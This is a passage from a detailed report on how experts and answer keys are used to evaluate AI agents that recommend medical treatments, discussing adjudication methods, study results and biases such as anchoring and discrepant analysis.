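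More of the options would also be uncertain. When the only evidence for a repurposed drug is a few case reports, a careful specialist may rate it 5. In NOHARM, recommending an uncertain option is not a harmful error, but it still lowers precision. If a third of the reasonable treatments for a disease are uncertain, an agent that suggests them will have lower precision than one that suggests only established treatments. Reporting uncertain treatments separately would avoid this.

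Possible treatments are also harder to list for a rare disease that has no approved treatment. A specialist in urinary infections can list nearly all the antibiotics worth considering, but the candidates for such a rare disease may include any existing drug that acts on the right protein, and new research can add more at any time.

Acceptable treatments are also harder to list for patients with several illnesses, because the right choice of one treatment can depend on another. For the woman with an ulcer described earlier, stopping the acid suppressant is much riskier if she keeps taking aspirin. A single rating for "stop the acid suppressant" cannot reflect this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they treated actions as largely independent, apart from simple relationships such as equivalent alternatives. Specialists could rate whole plans instead, but ten yes-or-no decisions can combine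 into 1,024 plans.

### Adding options and scoring earlier systems again

A catalogue can start incomplete if evaluators keep adding to it. After each round of testing, they can pool the recommendations that matched no entry and have specialists rate them blind, as in the pooling method from search evaluation. They should then add all the rated recommendations to the catalogue, marked as accepted, rejected or, where specialists cannot decide, undetermined.

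When specialists add an action to the catalogue, evaluators have to score the earlier systems again. Suppose a catalogue has five required actions for a patient, and agent X recommends four of them plus an unlisted drug. Its recall is 4/5, or 0.80. A year later, agent Y gives exactly the same advice. Specialists review the unlisted drug, decide that the patient needs it, and add it as a sixth required action. Y's recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Y appears to be better than X until the evaluator scores X again and it also gets 0.83. An agent that had recommended only the original four actions would fall from 0.80 to 4/6, or 0.67.

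If the new drug is an alternative to one already in the catalogue, specialists should record it that way. Otherwise every agent that chose the older drug would get a penalty for omitting the new one.

Rescoring old systems is cheap if the evaluator has saved their answers. The ARISE Network software for checking submissions saves each response in full. According to its instructions, running a large model through the whole test costs an estimated $125 to $400. An evaluator with saved answers avoids that cost and pays only for the new matching and the specialists' time. The evaluator can also rescore systems that their developers have since withdrawn.

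Reviewing only the newest system's unmatched recommendations would give it an unfair advantage, because specialists would add its good recommendations to the catalogue but not those of earlier systems. If there are too many unmatched recommendations to review, specialists can rate a random sample from every system.

Existing ratings go out of date too, so each version of the catalogue should have a date, and anyone who publishes a score should state which version they used.

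## How do experts judge a plan that has no reference answer?

When a case has no catalogue, or an agent recommends something outside the catalogue, experts have to judge the recommendation itself. Many studies ask a few doctors how good an answer looks. In adjudication, which is more demanding, qualified reviewers follow a stated procedure to decide whether each drug is appropriate for the patient, inappropriate or undetermined.

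### An adjudication procedure

The evaluator first chooses reviewers who have treated the disease, preferably at different hospitals. For a very rare disease, the evaluator may have to look abroad. A plan for a patient with several illnesses needs reviewers from several specialties, because a cardiologist may miss a risk that a lung specialist would notice.

Each reviewer receives the same information the agent had and writes a treatment plan before seeing the agent's. This keeps the agent's plan from anchoring the reviewer's judgement and helps reveal anything the agent left out.

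The evaluator then pools the agent's drugs with those proposed by doctors or other agents and hides who proposed what. Experts may still be able to tell which proposals came from an AI. Benary, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, gave members of a Berlin cancer board unlabelled lists of treatments and asked how likely each was to have come from an AI, from 0 to 10. The median answer was 2 for an expert's lists and 7.5 or 8 for those compiled from language models. Putting every proposal into the same format and length would make the source harder to guess.

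Reviewers rate each drug separately and privately, on a scale the evaluator defined in advance, and give a reason for every low rating. They then discuss their differences and rate the drugs again. The evaluator should keep both sets of ratings, because the final ones alone do not show whether the reviewers agreed from the start or one of them persuaded the others. The evaluator also needs to set a rule beforehand for drugs the reviewers still disagree on.

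### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the best-known method of this kind in the 1980s to measure how often doctors overused or underused medical procedures. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that doctors have to make decisions even though clinical trials often do not exist or do not cover the details of individual patients. Under the method, a treatment is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

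The organisers review the research and send panel members a summary and a list of precisely described types of patient. One description, for heart procedures, specifies how severe the chest pain is, which arteries are narrowed, how well the heart pumps, and the risk of surgery. Working at home, panel members rate the treatment for each type of patient from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, and each has a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's. They discuss the differences and rate again. The moderator does not push for consensus. The meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding.

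Unless the panel disagrees, the median rating determines whether a treatment is judged appropriate (7 to 9), uncertain (4 to 6) or inappropriate (1 to 3), the same bands as in NOHARM. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* gives the usual threshold for disagreement in a panel of eight to ten people, which is at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. If the panel disagrees, the treatment is uncertain whatever its median, a rule that *The Post-thrombotic Syndrome* also uses. The table shows invented ratings by nine reviewers.

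| Drug | Ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Q | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | Uncertain |
| R | 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain (disagreement) |

The panel thinks Q's benefits and harms are about equal. A third of the panel expects R to do more harm than good, and the rest expect a clear benefit. Reporting only "uncertain" for both, or only the medians, would hide this difference.

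Studies of AI recommendations often have only two or three reviewers, so they can't have three ratings at each end of the scale. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes a stricter rule that would work for these studies. It counts reviewers as disagreeing if at least one rating is in the lowest band and at least one is in the highest.

According to Fitch and colleagues, a rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater cannot judge. A separate "unable to judge" option removes this ambiguity, but the evaluator has to decide how to count it. The i-CONSENT panel offered "Don't know" and did not count those answers toward the size of the panel. If six of nine reviewers chose that option for a drug and the other three rated it 8, the median would be 8, even though most of the panel had no opinion. The evaluator should set a minimum number of ratings and report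 any drug with fewer as undetermined.

The method has an additional round in which experts judge whether a treatment is necessary, meaning that doctors must offer it to this type of patient. This is a higher standard than being appropriate. Reviewers of an agent's plan can use it to distinguish omissions that count as errors from drugs that would have been reasonable but optional additions.

### Separating plausible drugs from supported ones

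A reviewer may rate a drug highly because trials support it, or because it ought to work in theory. To distinguish these reasons, the evaluator can ask the reviewer to grade the evidence as well as rate the drug.

| Grade | Evidence for the drug in this disease |
|---|---|
| Approved use | A regulator has approved it |
| Guideline-backed off-label use | A guideline recommends it, although the label does not cover it |
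| Case reports | Doctors have described patients who improved, without a comparison group |
| Mechanism only | It acts on a process involved in the disease, but nobody has reported trying it |

Cancer specialists already use scales like this. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) describes OncoKB, a database that links tumour mutations to drugs. At its top level, US regulators recognise that the mutation predicts a response to an approved drug. The next level rests on professional guidelines, and the third on compelling clinical evidence. Lower entries rest on biological evidence alone. Other groups number their levels differently, so reporting the grade in words is safer.

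The grade measures the strength of the evidence for a drug, and the rating measures whether the drug is appropriate for the patient. An approved drug can still be wrong for a particular patient, while a drug supported only by case reports can be appropriate for someone who is dying and has tried everything else. When a drug is supported only by its mechanism, reviewers will usually have too little evidence to estimate the benefit, so it should remain undetermined even if they all find the idea attractive.

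### How rare-disease experts rated ATHENA-R1

Gao and colleagues asked experts to evaluate ATHENA-R1, the agent with 212 software tools, on cases that often lack treatment pathways. They recruited the experts through Rare As One, a network of rare-disease organisations supported by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Clinicians, researchers and patient advocates from 28 organisations supplied details for the cases, which included epilepsies, metabolic diseases and rare cancers. Twenty-three of these experts then completed 110 blinded comparisons, each on a disease they knew.

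In each comparison, the expert read two answers and their reasoning without seeing the names of the models. For each of eight criteria, the expert could prefer one answer, call both equally good, or say that neither did well. The expert also rated each answer from 1 to 5 and could choose "Unable to Judge".

| Criterion | ATHENA-R1 preferred | Equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 66.4% | 10.0% |
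| Success at the task | 63.6% | 10.9% |
| Possibility of harm | 61.8% | 11.8% |
| Agreement with clinical consensus | 59.1% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy | 58.2% | 18.2% |
| Clinical relevance | 57.3% | 18.2% |

On these six criteria, the experts preferred the other model in 16% to 20% of comparisons. ATHENA-R1's advantage was much larger on the remaining two, which concern the explanation. The experts preferred it in 95.5% of comparisons for how easily they could trace its reasoning and in 94.5% for how helpful its rationale was. The average ratings also differed more for traceable reasoning (4.67 for ATHENA-R1 and 1.54 for the other models) than for accuracy (3.99 and 2.82). Since ATHENA-R1's reasoning includes the results of its look-ups, some experts may have guessed which answer came from the agent.

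Its lowest average rating was 3.76, for possibility of harm, where a higher score means a safer answer. A few very unsafe answers among many good ones could produce this average, as could minor reservations about nearly all of them, so it does not show how many answers contained a dangerous recommendation.

Experts mainly compared ATHENA-R1 with Qwen3-8B, the small model from which Gao and colleagues built it. This was a sensible way to measure how much the tools and training had added, but Qwen3-8B was a weak baseline. On the paper's own test of 456 patient cases, it answered 39.2% correctly, compared with 72.2% for GPT-5 and 82.9% for ATHENA-R1. Experts also preferred ATHENA-R1 to several other models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but there were too few of these comparisons for a statistical test.

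### Why the preferred answer may still be wrong

Suppose one answer for a patient with heart failure recommends enalapril and ibuprofen, and another recommends only ibuprofen. Any cardiologist would prefer the first, but the ibuprofen in it could still make the patient worse. If one answer recommends metoprolol, the other recommends carvedilol, and they are otherwise the same, a reviewer who has to choose will rank one below the other, although both may be right.

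The options "Both are equally good" and "Neither did well" reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a reviewer who considers both answers unsafe can still choose the less unsafe one. In the ATHENA-R1 study, at most about a tenth of the comparisons on any of the six criteria in the table can have ended in "Neither did well", but that doesn't show that at least one answer was appropriate in all the others.

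A reviewer's preference also depends on which model the agent is compared with, so the same recommendations can win most comparisons against a poor model and lose most against a good one. To find out whether the recommendations are right, the evaluator has to ask the reviewer whether each drug is acceptable for this patient before the reviewer compares the two answers.

### One reviewer against two

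For the three hospital cases mentioned earlier, the physicians rated only ATHENA-R1's answers, using the same eight criteria. The table gives each physician's average rating.

| Patient and question | Average rating by each physician |
|---|---|
| Man with heart failure and recent kidney injury: which ACE inhibitor after bypass surgery? | 3.50, 3.38, 3.50 |
| Woman on warfarin for a mechanical heart valve, with an infected wound after a knee replacement: is levofloxacin safe, and what else could she take? | 2.75, 3.63, 4.25 |
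| Woman with severe asthma who has just had a heart attack: which beta-blocker? | 4.75, 4.38, 2.17 |

For the man, ATHENA-R1 recommended enalapril over his previous drug, lisinopril, and the physicians closely agreed that the answer was middling. For the woman on warfarin, it flagged levofloxacin's interaction with warfarin and suggested other antibiotics, including vancomycin and linezolid.

The asthma case has the highest overall average, 3.77, and the widest disagreement. ATHENA-R1 ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways, and recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol. But carvedilol also blocks the receptors that help keep the airways open, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication. The third physician may have given low ratings because of the carvedilol, in which case the two high scores hid a serious error.

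Missing ratings may also have concealed some of the disagreement. The third physician probably left two criteria blank, because an average of 2.17 fits six ratings that add up to 13. The paper reports that every physician gave every case at least 4 for success at the task, averaging 4.63. That average fits eight ratings rather than nine, and the missing one may well be the third physician's rating of this case.

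A large panel would not necessarily have helped. Under the RAND/UCLA threshold for nine people, a drug still counts as "appropriate" if one person rates it low and eight rate it high. Discussion gives the dissenter a chance to explain, but the others may not be persuaded. A sensible extra rule is that when any reviewer names a specific danger, someone checks it against the label and the patient's record before the votes count.

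Some evaluations have no second opinion. Spiess, Zitu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning*, collected 173 reviews of cancer treatment plans generated by a system called OncoBrain. In 50 of these, a specialist reviewed a case in their own field, with one specialist per case. Their ratings averaged 4.80 out of 5, where a higher score meant fewer concerns about safety or misinformation. These specialists had edited the cases beforehand, and they could see OncoBrain's reasoning and its own safety score. Fourteen other physicians contributed 78 reviews, which averaged 4.40 on the same question and included at least one rating of 1. An adjudicator would have checked whether the plan that received that rating was dangerous.

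### When experts disagree about danger

The study of intensive-care drug regimens by Chase and colleagues is more informative about individual errors. The seven pharmacists did not see each other's reviews or know which model had written each regimen. On average, they would have continued between 54.6% (Claude 2) and 67.3% (GPT-4) of the recommended drugs. Since they based these decisions on the panel's reference list, the figures partly measure agreement with that list.

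Each pharmacist also judged for themselves whether a regimen contained anything life-threatening. Seven pharmacists reviewed each of the seven cases, giving 49 reviews per model. The pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 8 of the reviews for GPT-4 (16.3%) and 28 for Claude 2 (57.1%). These rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The seven pharmacists made eight reports that a GPT-4 regimen was life-threatening, and these came from three cases. They were not unanimous about any of the three, because seven reports on one case would have left only one for the other two. Either some pharmacists missed a life-threatening error or others saw one where there was none. The published totals don't show which, but a discussion of the three cases might have.

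### Different from the doctors' plan but acceptable

Doctors' actual decisions can still help reviewers judge a plan, provided that the reviewers are free to accept one that differs from those decisions. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a Turkish hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a patient's cancer treatment. Two senior members of the board independently reviewed recommendations for 300 patients without knowing which model had made them, then resolved their differences by discussion.

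The two models were Gemini 2.5, which received treatment guidelines along with each case, and MedGemma, a medical model that did not. The researchers tested MedGemma at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

| Verdict | Gemini 2.5 | MedGemma, temperature 0 | MedGemma, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the board's decision | 245 | 171 | 187 |
| Acceptable but different | 23 | 64 | 54 |
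| Discordant | 32 | 65 | 59 |
| Safe | 251 | 187 | 188 |
| Potentially risky | 42 | 76 | 68 |
| Harmful | 7 | 37 | 44 |

The middle category covers plans that were clinically acceptable but differed from the board's decision in the order, intensity or scope of treatment. With this category, evaluators don't have to count every departure from the board as an error. But "discordant" includes both plans that conflicted with the board's decision and plans that were clinically inappropriate. The reviewers rated only seven of Gemini's plans as harmful, so at least 25 of its 32 discordant plans were not rated harmful. Some of those may have been good alternatives.

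The separate safety ratings add information beyond agreement with the board. The reviewers rated 49 of Gemini's plans as risky or harmful, and they must have classed at least 17 of these as acceptable or the same as the board's. Raising MedGemma's temperature brought 16 more plans into full agreement with the board, but the number of safe plans rose by only one.

Both reviewers belonged to the board whose decisions served as the reference, which Farzaliyeva and colleagues recognise as a possible source of bias. They also did not record how often the two reviewers agreed before discussion.

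Berman used clearer categories in a study of a molecular tumour board, which chooses cancer drugs according to mutations in the tumour. An answer was "Reference" if it matched the board's recommendation, "Alternative" if it was a different but possible treatment, and "Off-base" if it made no sense for the patient. When software wrote the questions to the model, 32% of answers matched and 16% were alternatives. When a clinician wrote them, 25% matched and 38% were alternatives. The extra category therefore changes which questions score better. The software's score higher on matches alone, but the clinician's score higher, by 63% to 48%, if alternatives are accepted. The sample was tiny, and the model was an early, small one.

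### Treatments the expert had not listed

A 2023 study by Benary and colleagues is an early example of adjudication finding something useful outside a reference list. They invented ten cancer patients with a total of 59 genetic changes in their tumours. One expert and four language models each listed suitable treatments for every patient. Measured against the expert's lists, the models' F1 scores were between 0.04 and 0.19. A newer version of ChatGPT, tested afterwards, reached 0.26.

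The members of the Berlin board then reviewed the lists. In 37 of 43 responses they preferred the expert's list, often because the models' references were unreliable. ChatGPT had given 85 different trial registration numbers, 27 of which did not exist. But the board also found two clinically useful treatments that only the models had suggested.

One suggested treatment was a drug that blocks male hormones, for a patient with a rare salivary gland cancer. Tumours with this patient's combination of mutations usually carry the receptor for these hormones. The expert had not suggested the drug because the case included no test for the receptor, so the scoring counted a reasonable idea as a false positive. The best verdict would probably have been to test the tumour and consider the drug if the receptor was present.

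### What tumour boards' disagreements mean

Reviewers may disagree because one of them has made a mistake, because the case lacks important information, or because the patient has more than one good option. Studies that present the same cases to several tumour boards help show how common the last explanation might be.

In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers, to 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria. Every centre received the same scans and test results. The researchers asked the centres to assume that each patient was otherwise fit and wanted the fullest possible treatment, so differences in patients' wishes could not explain different plans.

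Depending on the case, between 9.5% and 61.9% of centres supported the most popular plan, with a median of 33.3%. Ignoring whether chemotherapy and radiotherapy came before or after surgery, and whether doctors added heat treatment, raised the median only to 47.6%. Yet within each centre, the specialists rated their consensus at an average of 9.5 out of 10.

For a tumour behind the knee, the 21 centres produced 18 different plans. Three plans had two supporters each and the other 15 had one. If an agent had copied one centre's plan exactly and been scored against another's, with both centres chosen at random, the chance of a match would have been 3 in 210, or 1.4%. In the colorectal results, Gemini fully agreed with the board on 81.7% of patients, but that figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a second board would have agreed with the first.

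The centres agreed most, at 61.9%, on a type of tumour for which a trial had reported excellent results with radiotherapy before surgery. For a slow-growing tumour in the abdomen, where the trial evidence is disputed, 11 centres recommended surgery alone and 9 added radiotherapy. Roohani and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to a lack of evidence, along with each centre's long-standing habits. Those habits would explain why specialists were so sure of plans that most other centres did not share. They are also a good reason to choose reviewers from different hospitals.

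Evidence seems to matter in the same way for targeted cancer drugs. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* (Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues, 2022) compared boards in Heidelberg and Berlin that had independently reviewed the same genetic data from 40 patients without a standard treatment. The average overlap was 66%, measured as the number of shared options divided by the length of the shorter list. A board that named two drugs would therefore overlap completely with one that named the same two and a third. The boards agreed more often on options supported by clinical evidence than on those supported only by laboratory research. They agreed on only one of the 25 drug combinations they recommended.

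Such differences are not always between equally good options. Roohani and colleagues describe a British comparison in which 12 centres reviewed 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. For 11 of the patients, some centres recommended surgery intended to cure and others recommended only palliative care. For many of these 11, at least one of the two plans was probably a serious mistake. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* (2026) finds that lung cancer boards differ most on intermediate cases, where it is unclear whether surgeons can remove the whole tumour.

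Reviewers' first choices don't show whether they would reject each other's treatments, because a centre that recommends surgery alone may also consider surgery with radiotherapy acceptable. Each reviewer therefore needs to rate the others' choices as well as their own. If the reviewers accept each other's choices, the patient has more than one appropriate treatment. If they reject them, the evaluator can ask what facts about the patient would change their minds. If the answer is a missing test result, the verdict depends on that result. If someone overlooked an allergy or contraindication, they made an error. If the reviewers have the same facts, understand each other's reasons and still expect the other treatment to cause harm, it remains undetermined whether that treatment is appropriate.

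## What biases enter when experts review the AI's own output?

Asking experts what is wrong with the AI's answer is quicker than having them write their own plan for each patient first, as in the adjudication procedure described earlier. But an expert who starts from the AI's answer may overlook a problem that the AI also missed, or accept a doubtful drug because the AI made a plausible case for it. The evaluator can also unintentionally favour the AI by choosing which recommendations the experts review and what they may consult.

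### Why the NHS study had no answer key

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b on patients' records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The model read each patient's coded history, listed any medication problems and proposed what to do about them, without access to drug references or guidelines.

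The team first looked for correct answers in the records, which include codes for the outcome of a medication review, such as a recommendation to stop or continue a drug. If those codes were reliable, medication should have changed more often after reviews that found a problem. Medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The difference was no clearer over shorter or longer periods.

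Fixed safety rules worked better, but not well enough. The team searched for patients flagged by these rules, such as those taking a beta-blocker despite having asthma. A clinician reviewed 73 of them and judged that the rule did not call for any action in 22 cases, although 20 of those 22 patients had another medication problem.

Normand and colleagues therefore had one clinician, an expert in medication safety, grade the model's output directly. They chose 300 patients: 100 who had met a safety rule, 100 similar patients who had not, and 100 others who had met no rule, half of whom the model had flagged. They then excluded 23 with poor data, leaving 277. The clinician saw each patient's record together with the model's answer, marked each problem as correct or incorrect, added any the model had missed, and judged the proposed action.

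### Finding a problem and fixing it

| Clinician's verdict | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the model flagged one | 206 of 206 (sensitivity 100%) |
| Had no problem, and the model flagged none | 59 of 71 (specificity 83.1%) |
| The model's whole output was correct | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The 130 fully correct outputs include those for the 59 patients who had no problem. Among the 206 patients who had problems, the model identified every problem and proposed the right action for only 71, about a third.

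The team counted 178 failures in 148 patients and classed 153 (86%) as failures to account for context. In 51, the model acted confidently when it should have sought more information. In 49, it applied a guideline that did not suit the patient. For example, it advised restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. In 30, it misunderstood how British doctors prescribe. One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg, and the model advised stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. In the other 23, its recommendation had the right goal but an unsafe method, such as stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it.

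Only 25 failures were plain factual errors. The model made three different mistakes about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, including calling it an opioid. The 86% figure depends on what counts as a knowledge failure. The paper attributes the 30 misunderstandings of British practice to missing knowledge, and counting those as knowledge failures would lower the figure to 69%. The prompt may also have caused some of the overconfidence, because it required specific actions and ruled out simply referring the patient to a specialist.

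A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and that 43.5% would have caused only mild harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The model recommended that a patient with heart failure immediately stop verapamil, without accounting for the fact that she took it to control her heart rate.

### Did the model's answer influence the clinician?

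Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Normand and colleagues recognise that it probably raised the clinician's agreement with the model, and they tried to estimate by how much. They ran the model ten times on each patient. When it had flagged a patient the first time, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs. When it had not, it stayed silent in only 62.9%. They then applied these rates to the clinician's verdicts:

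(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 = 87.8%

The researchers treat this figure as the highest accuracy such an inconsistent model could achieve. In 95.7% of patients, the model and the clinician agreed on whether there was a problem. That is 7.9 percentage points above the maximum, and the researchers attribute at least this difference to anchoring.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The two rates describe patients whom the model had first flagged (218) or not flagged (59), but the team multiplied them by the numbers of patients whom the clinician judged to have a problem (206) or not (71). More importantly, a model's accuracy can be higher than its consistency. If a model is right about any patient 90% of the time and makes its errors at random, two of its runs will agree, by both being right or both being wrong, only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

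However, the repeated runs contain evidence of anchoring. If the model's answer had no effect on the clinician, the clinician's verdicts should match any other run about as well as they match the run the clinician saw. But the clinician found no problem in any of the 59 unflagged patients, and a new run would flag about 22 of them. The run the clinician saw agreed with the clinician on 95.7% of patients. If the published rates hold for all 277 patients, a new run would agree on 85% to 91%, depending on which flagged patients it failed to flag again.

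This gap of roughly 5 to 11 points suggests the verdicts depended on what the model happened to flag. It doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. The clinician may have accepted false alarms, or the flags may have pointed to real problems the clinician would otherwise have missed. In the second case, the clinician probably also missed real problems in some of the 59 unflagged patients. If that happened in ten of them, sensitivity would be 206/216, or 95%, instead of 100%.

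Comparing runs also cannot detect anchoring on mistakes the model makes every time, because every run then matches the mistaken verdict. So the total effect of anchoring could be larger than the gap.

### Reviewing only the unlisted drugs

Even without anchoring, experts can produce a biased score if they review only some of the recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations for patients whose reference lists contain 80 drugs in total. Sixty recommendations match the lists and 40 do not. Reviewers look only at the 40 unlisted drugs and accept 20, which the evaluator adds to the lists.

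In a full review, the experts would also have rejected 6 of the 60 matching drugs and 2 of the 20 listed drugs that the agent left out. They would have named 25 appropriate drugs missing from both the lists and the agent's recommendations.

| | Before review | Unlisted drugs reviewed | Everything reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 74/100 = 0.74 |
| Recall | 60/80 = 0.75 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 74/117 = 0.63 |

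When reviewers see only unlisted drugs, neither precision nor recall can fall, because listed drugs keep their credit and nobody looks for further omissions. In this example, the partial review moves precision closer to its true value, because counting all 40 unlisted drugs as wrong was a worse mistake, but it moves recall further from its true value. A higher score is also not evidence that the reviewers judged well. If they had tossed a coin for each unlisted drug, they would have accepted 20 on average and raised precision to the same 0.80.

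Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this mistake discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, then use a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. The FDA's guidance on reporting such studies gives an example with 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The third test agrees with the new one on 8 of the other 9, so apparent agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both original tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agreed. The revised figures imply that the new test detects 45 of 46 people with the disease (98%), when it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%).

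The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements with a coin toss would improve apparent agreement. It cites early critiques by Hadgu (*The Lancet*, 1996) and Miller (1998, subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right"). Discrepant testing continued after these critiques, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* still gives it as an example of how bias enters studies of laboratory tests.

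The bias grows when the test used to settle disagreements resembles the new test. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a test that identifies gut infections from their genetic material. Four studies used other tests based on the same technique to settle disagreements. These tests would be expected to agree with the new one, and they generally did when only the new test had found an infection. An evaluator who uses one language model to settle disagreements between another model and a reference list runs a similar risk.

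To avoid the bias, the FDA advises checking at least some of the cases where the two tests agree against the best available standard. For drugs, this means reviewers should also check a random sample of the recommended drugs that match the list, and look for omissions. In the example above, checking 30 of the 60 matching drugs would increase the number of reviews from 40 to 70. Looking for omissions takes more work because reviewers have to consider the whole patient.

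Reviewing only disagreements is sound when the purpose is to compare two agents on the same patients. A drug that both recommend adds equally to their totals of good or bad drugs, so the difference between the totals depends only on drugs that only one agent recommended. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* applies this idea to an updated diagnostic model and its predecessor, so experts had to judge only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The estimated specificity was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation, but with a wider margin of error. For drugs, the method can identify which agent recommends more bad ones, but calculating either agent's precision also requires knowing how many of the shared drugs were appropriate.

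### When the answer key uses the AI's own sources

A study has incorporation bias when its answer key depends partly on the system being tested. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, which checks hospital prescriptions against a knowledge base of facts extracted from drug documents. The study tested it on the records and prescriptions of 100 inpatients, checking each patient for five kinds of risk, for a total of 500 checks.

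A senior pharmacist first did the checks from memory, then repeated them using the system's own knowledge base and found 37 problems, which became the answer key.

| Reviewer | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Hospital's older rule-based software | 25 | 23 | 52.1% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their system, PharmGraph-Auditor, finds far more problems than a human expert. But if its knowledge base lacks a risk, the system will probably miss it, and so may the pharmacist who relies on the same knowledge base. If both miss it, the risk never enters the answer key, and the system's score doesn't drop.

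This bias affects the older software most. Doctors and pharmacists have maintained its rules for more than 20 years, so it may cover risks that the knowledge base doesn't. If two of the older software's 23 false alarms were real problems that both the pharmacist and PharmGraph-Auditor had missed, the answer key would contain 39 problems. The older software would have found 27 of them and PharmGraph-Auditor 26, which would reverse their order on recall. Nobody has shown that any of the 23 were real, but a second pharmacist with independent references could have checked them in about an afternoon.

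The pharmacist rejected 9 of the system's 35 warnings rather than simply accepting them all. Some of the rejected warnings were about saline, which hospitals routinely use to dissolve drugs and flush lines, although its label does not list those uses. The system's lead over the older software is therefore more believable in precision than in recall.

The NHS study's model comparison has a similar weakness. The study used the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b's output as the answer key for an automated comparison of six configurations, and the configuration the clinician had reviewed came first. It may well be the best of the six, but another model that found a different real problem could get credit only if the clinician had also noticed it.

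The FDA considers it misleading to compare a new diagnostic test with any procedure that includes it, and expects such a comparison to favour the test. Evaluators of treatment agents can follow the same principle by giving reviewers sources that the agent does not use. This is difficult for rare diseases, where the agent and reviewers may depend on the same few case reports.

### Physicians who trusted wrong AI advice

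In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether experienced doctors notice when an AI is wrong if they can see what happened to the patients. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented rare disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

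The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
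| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels also kept the physicians from seeing the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug.

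The labels explain the roughly 20-point difference between the groups, but probably not all of the overrating. Physicians rated the useless drug at 47 even for patients whom the AI had labeled less sensitive, perhaps because most treated patients recovered. Vinas and colleagues did not test physicians without labels, so the experiments do not show how well physicians would have judged the drug on their own.

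The conditions were also artificial. The physicians knew only what they learned about the disease in the experiment, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was reasonable to defer to it at the start. A cardiologist reviewing an AI's plan for ordinary heart failure has much more knowledge to check it against. A reviewer who has seen a disease only once or twice is closer to the position of these physicians.

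In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more than other physicians did. Choosing sceptical reviewers may therefore do little to reduce the AI's influence on the review.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's plan

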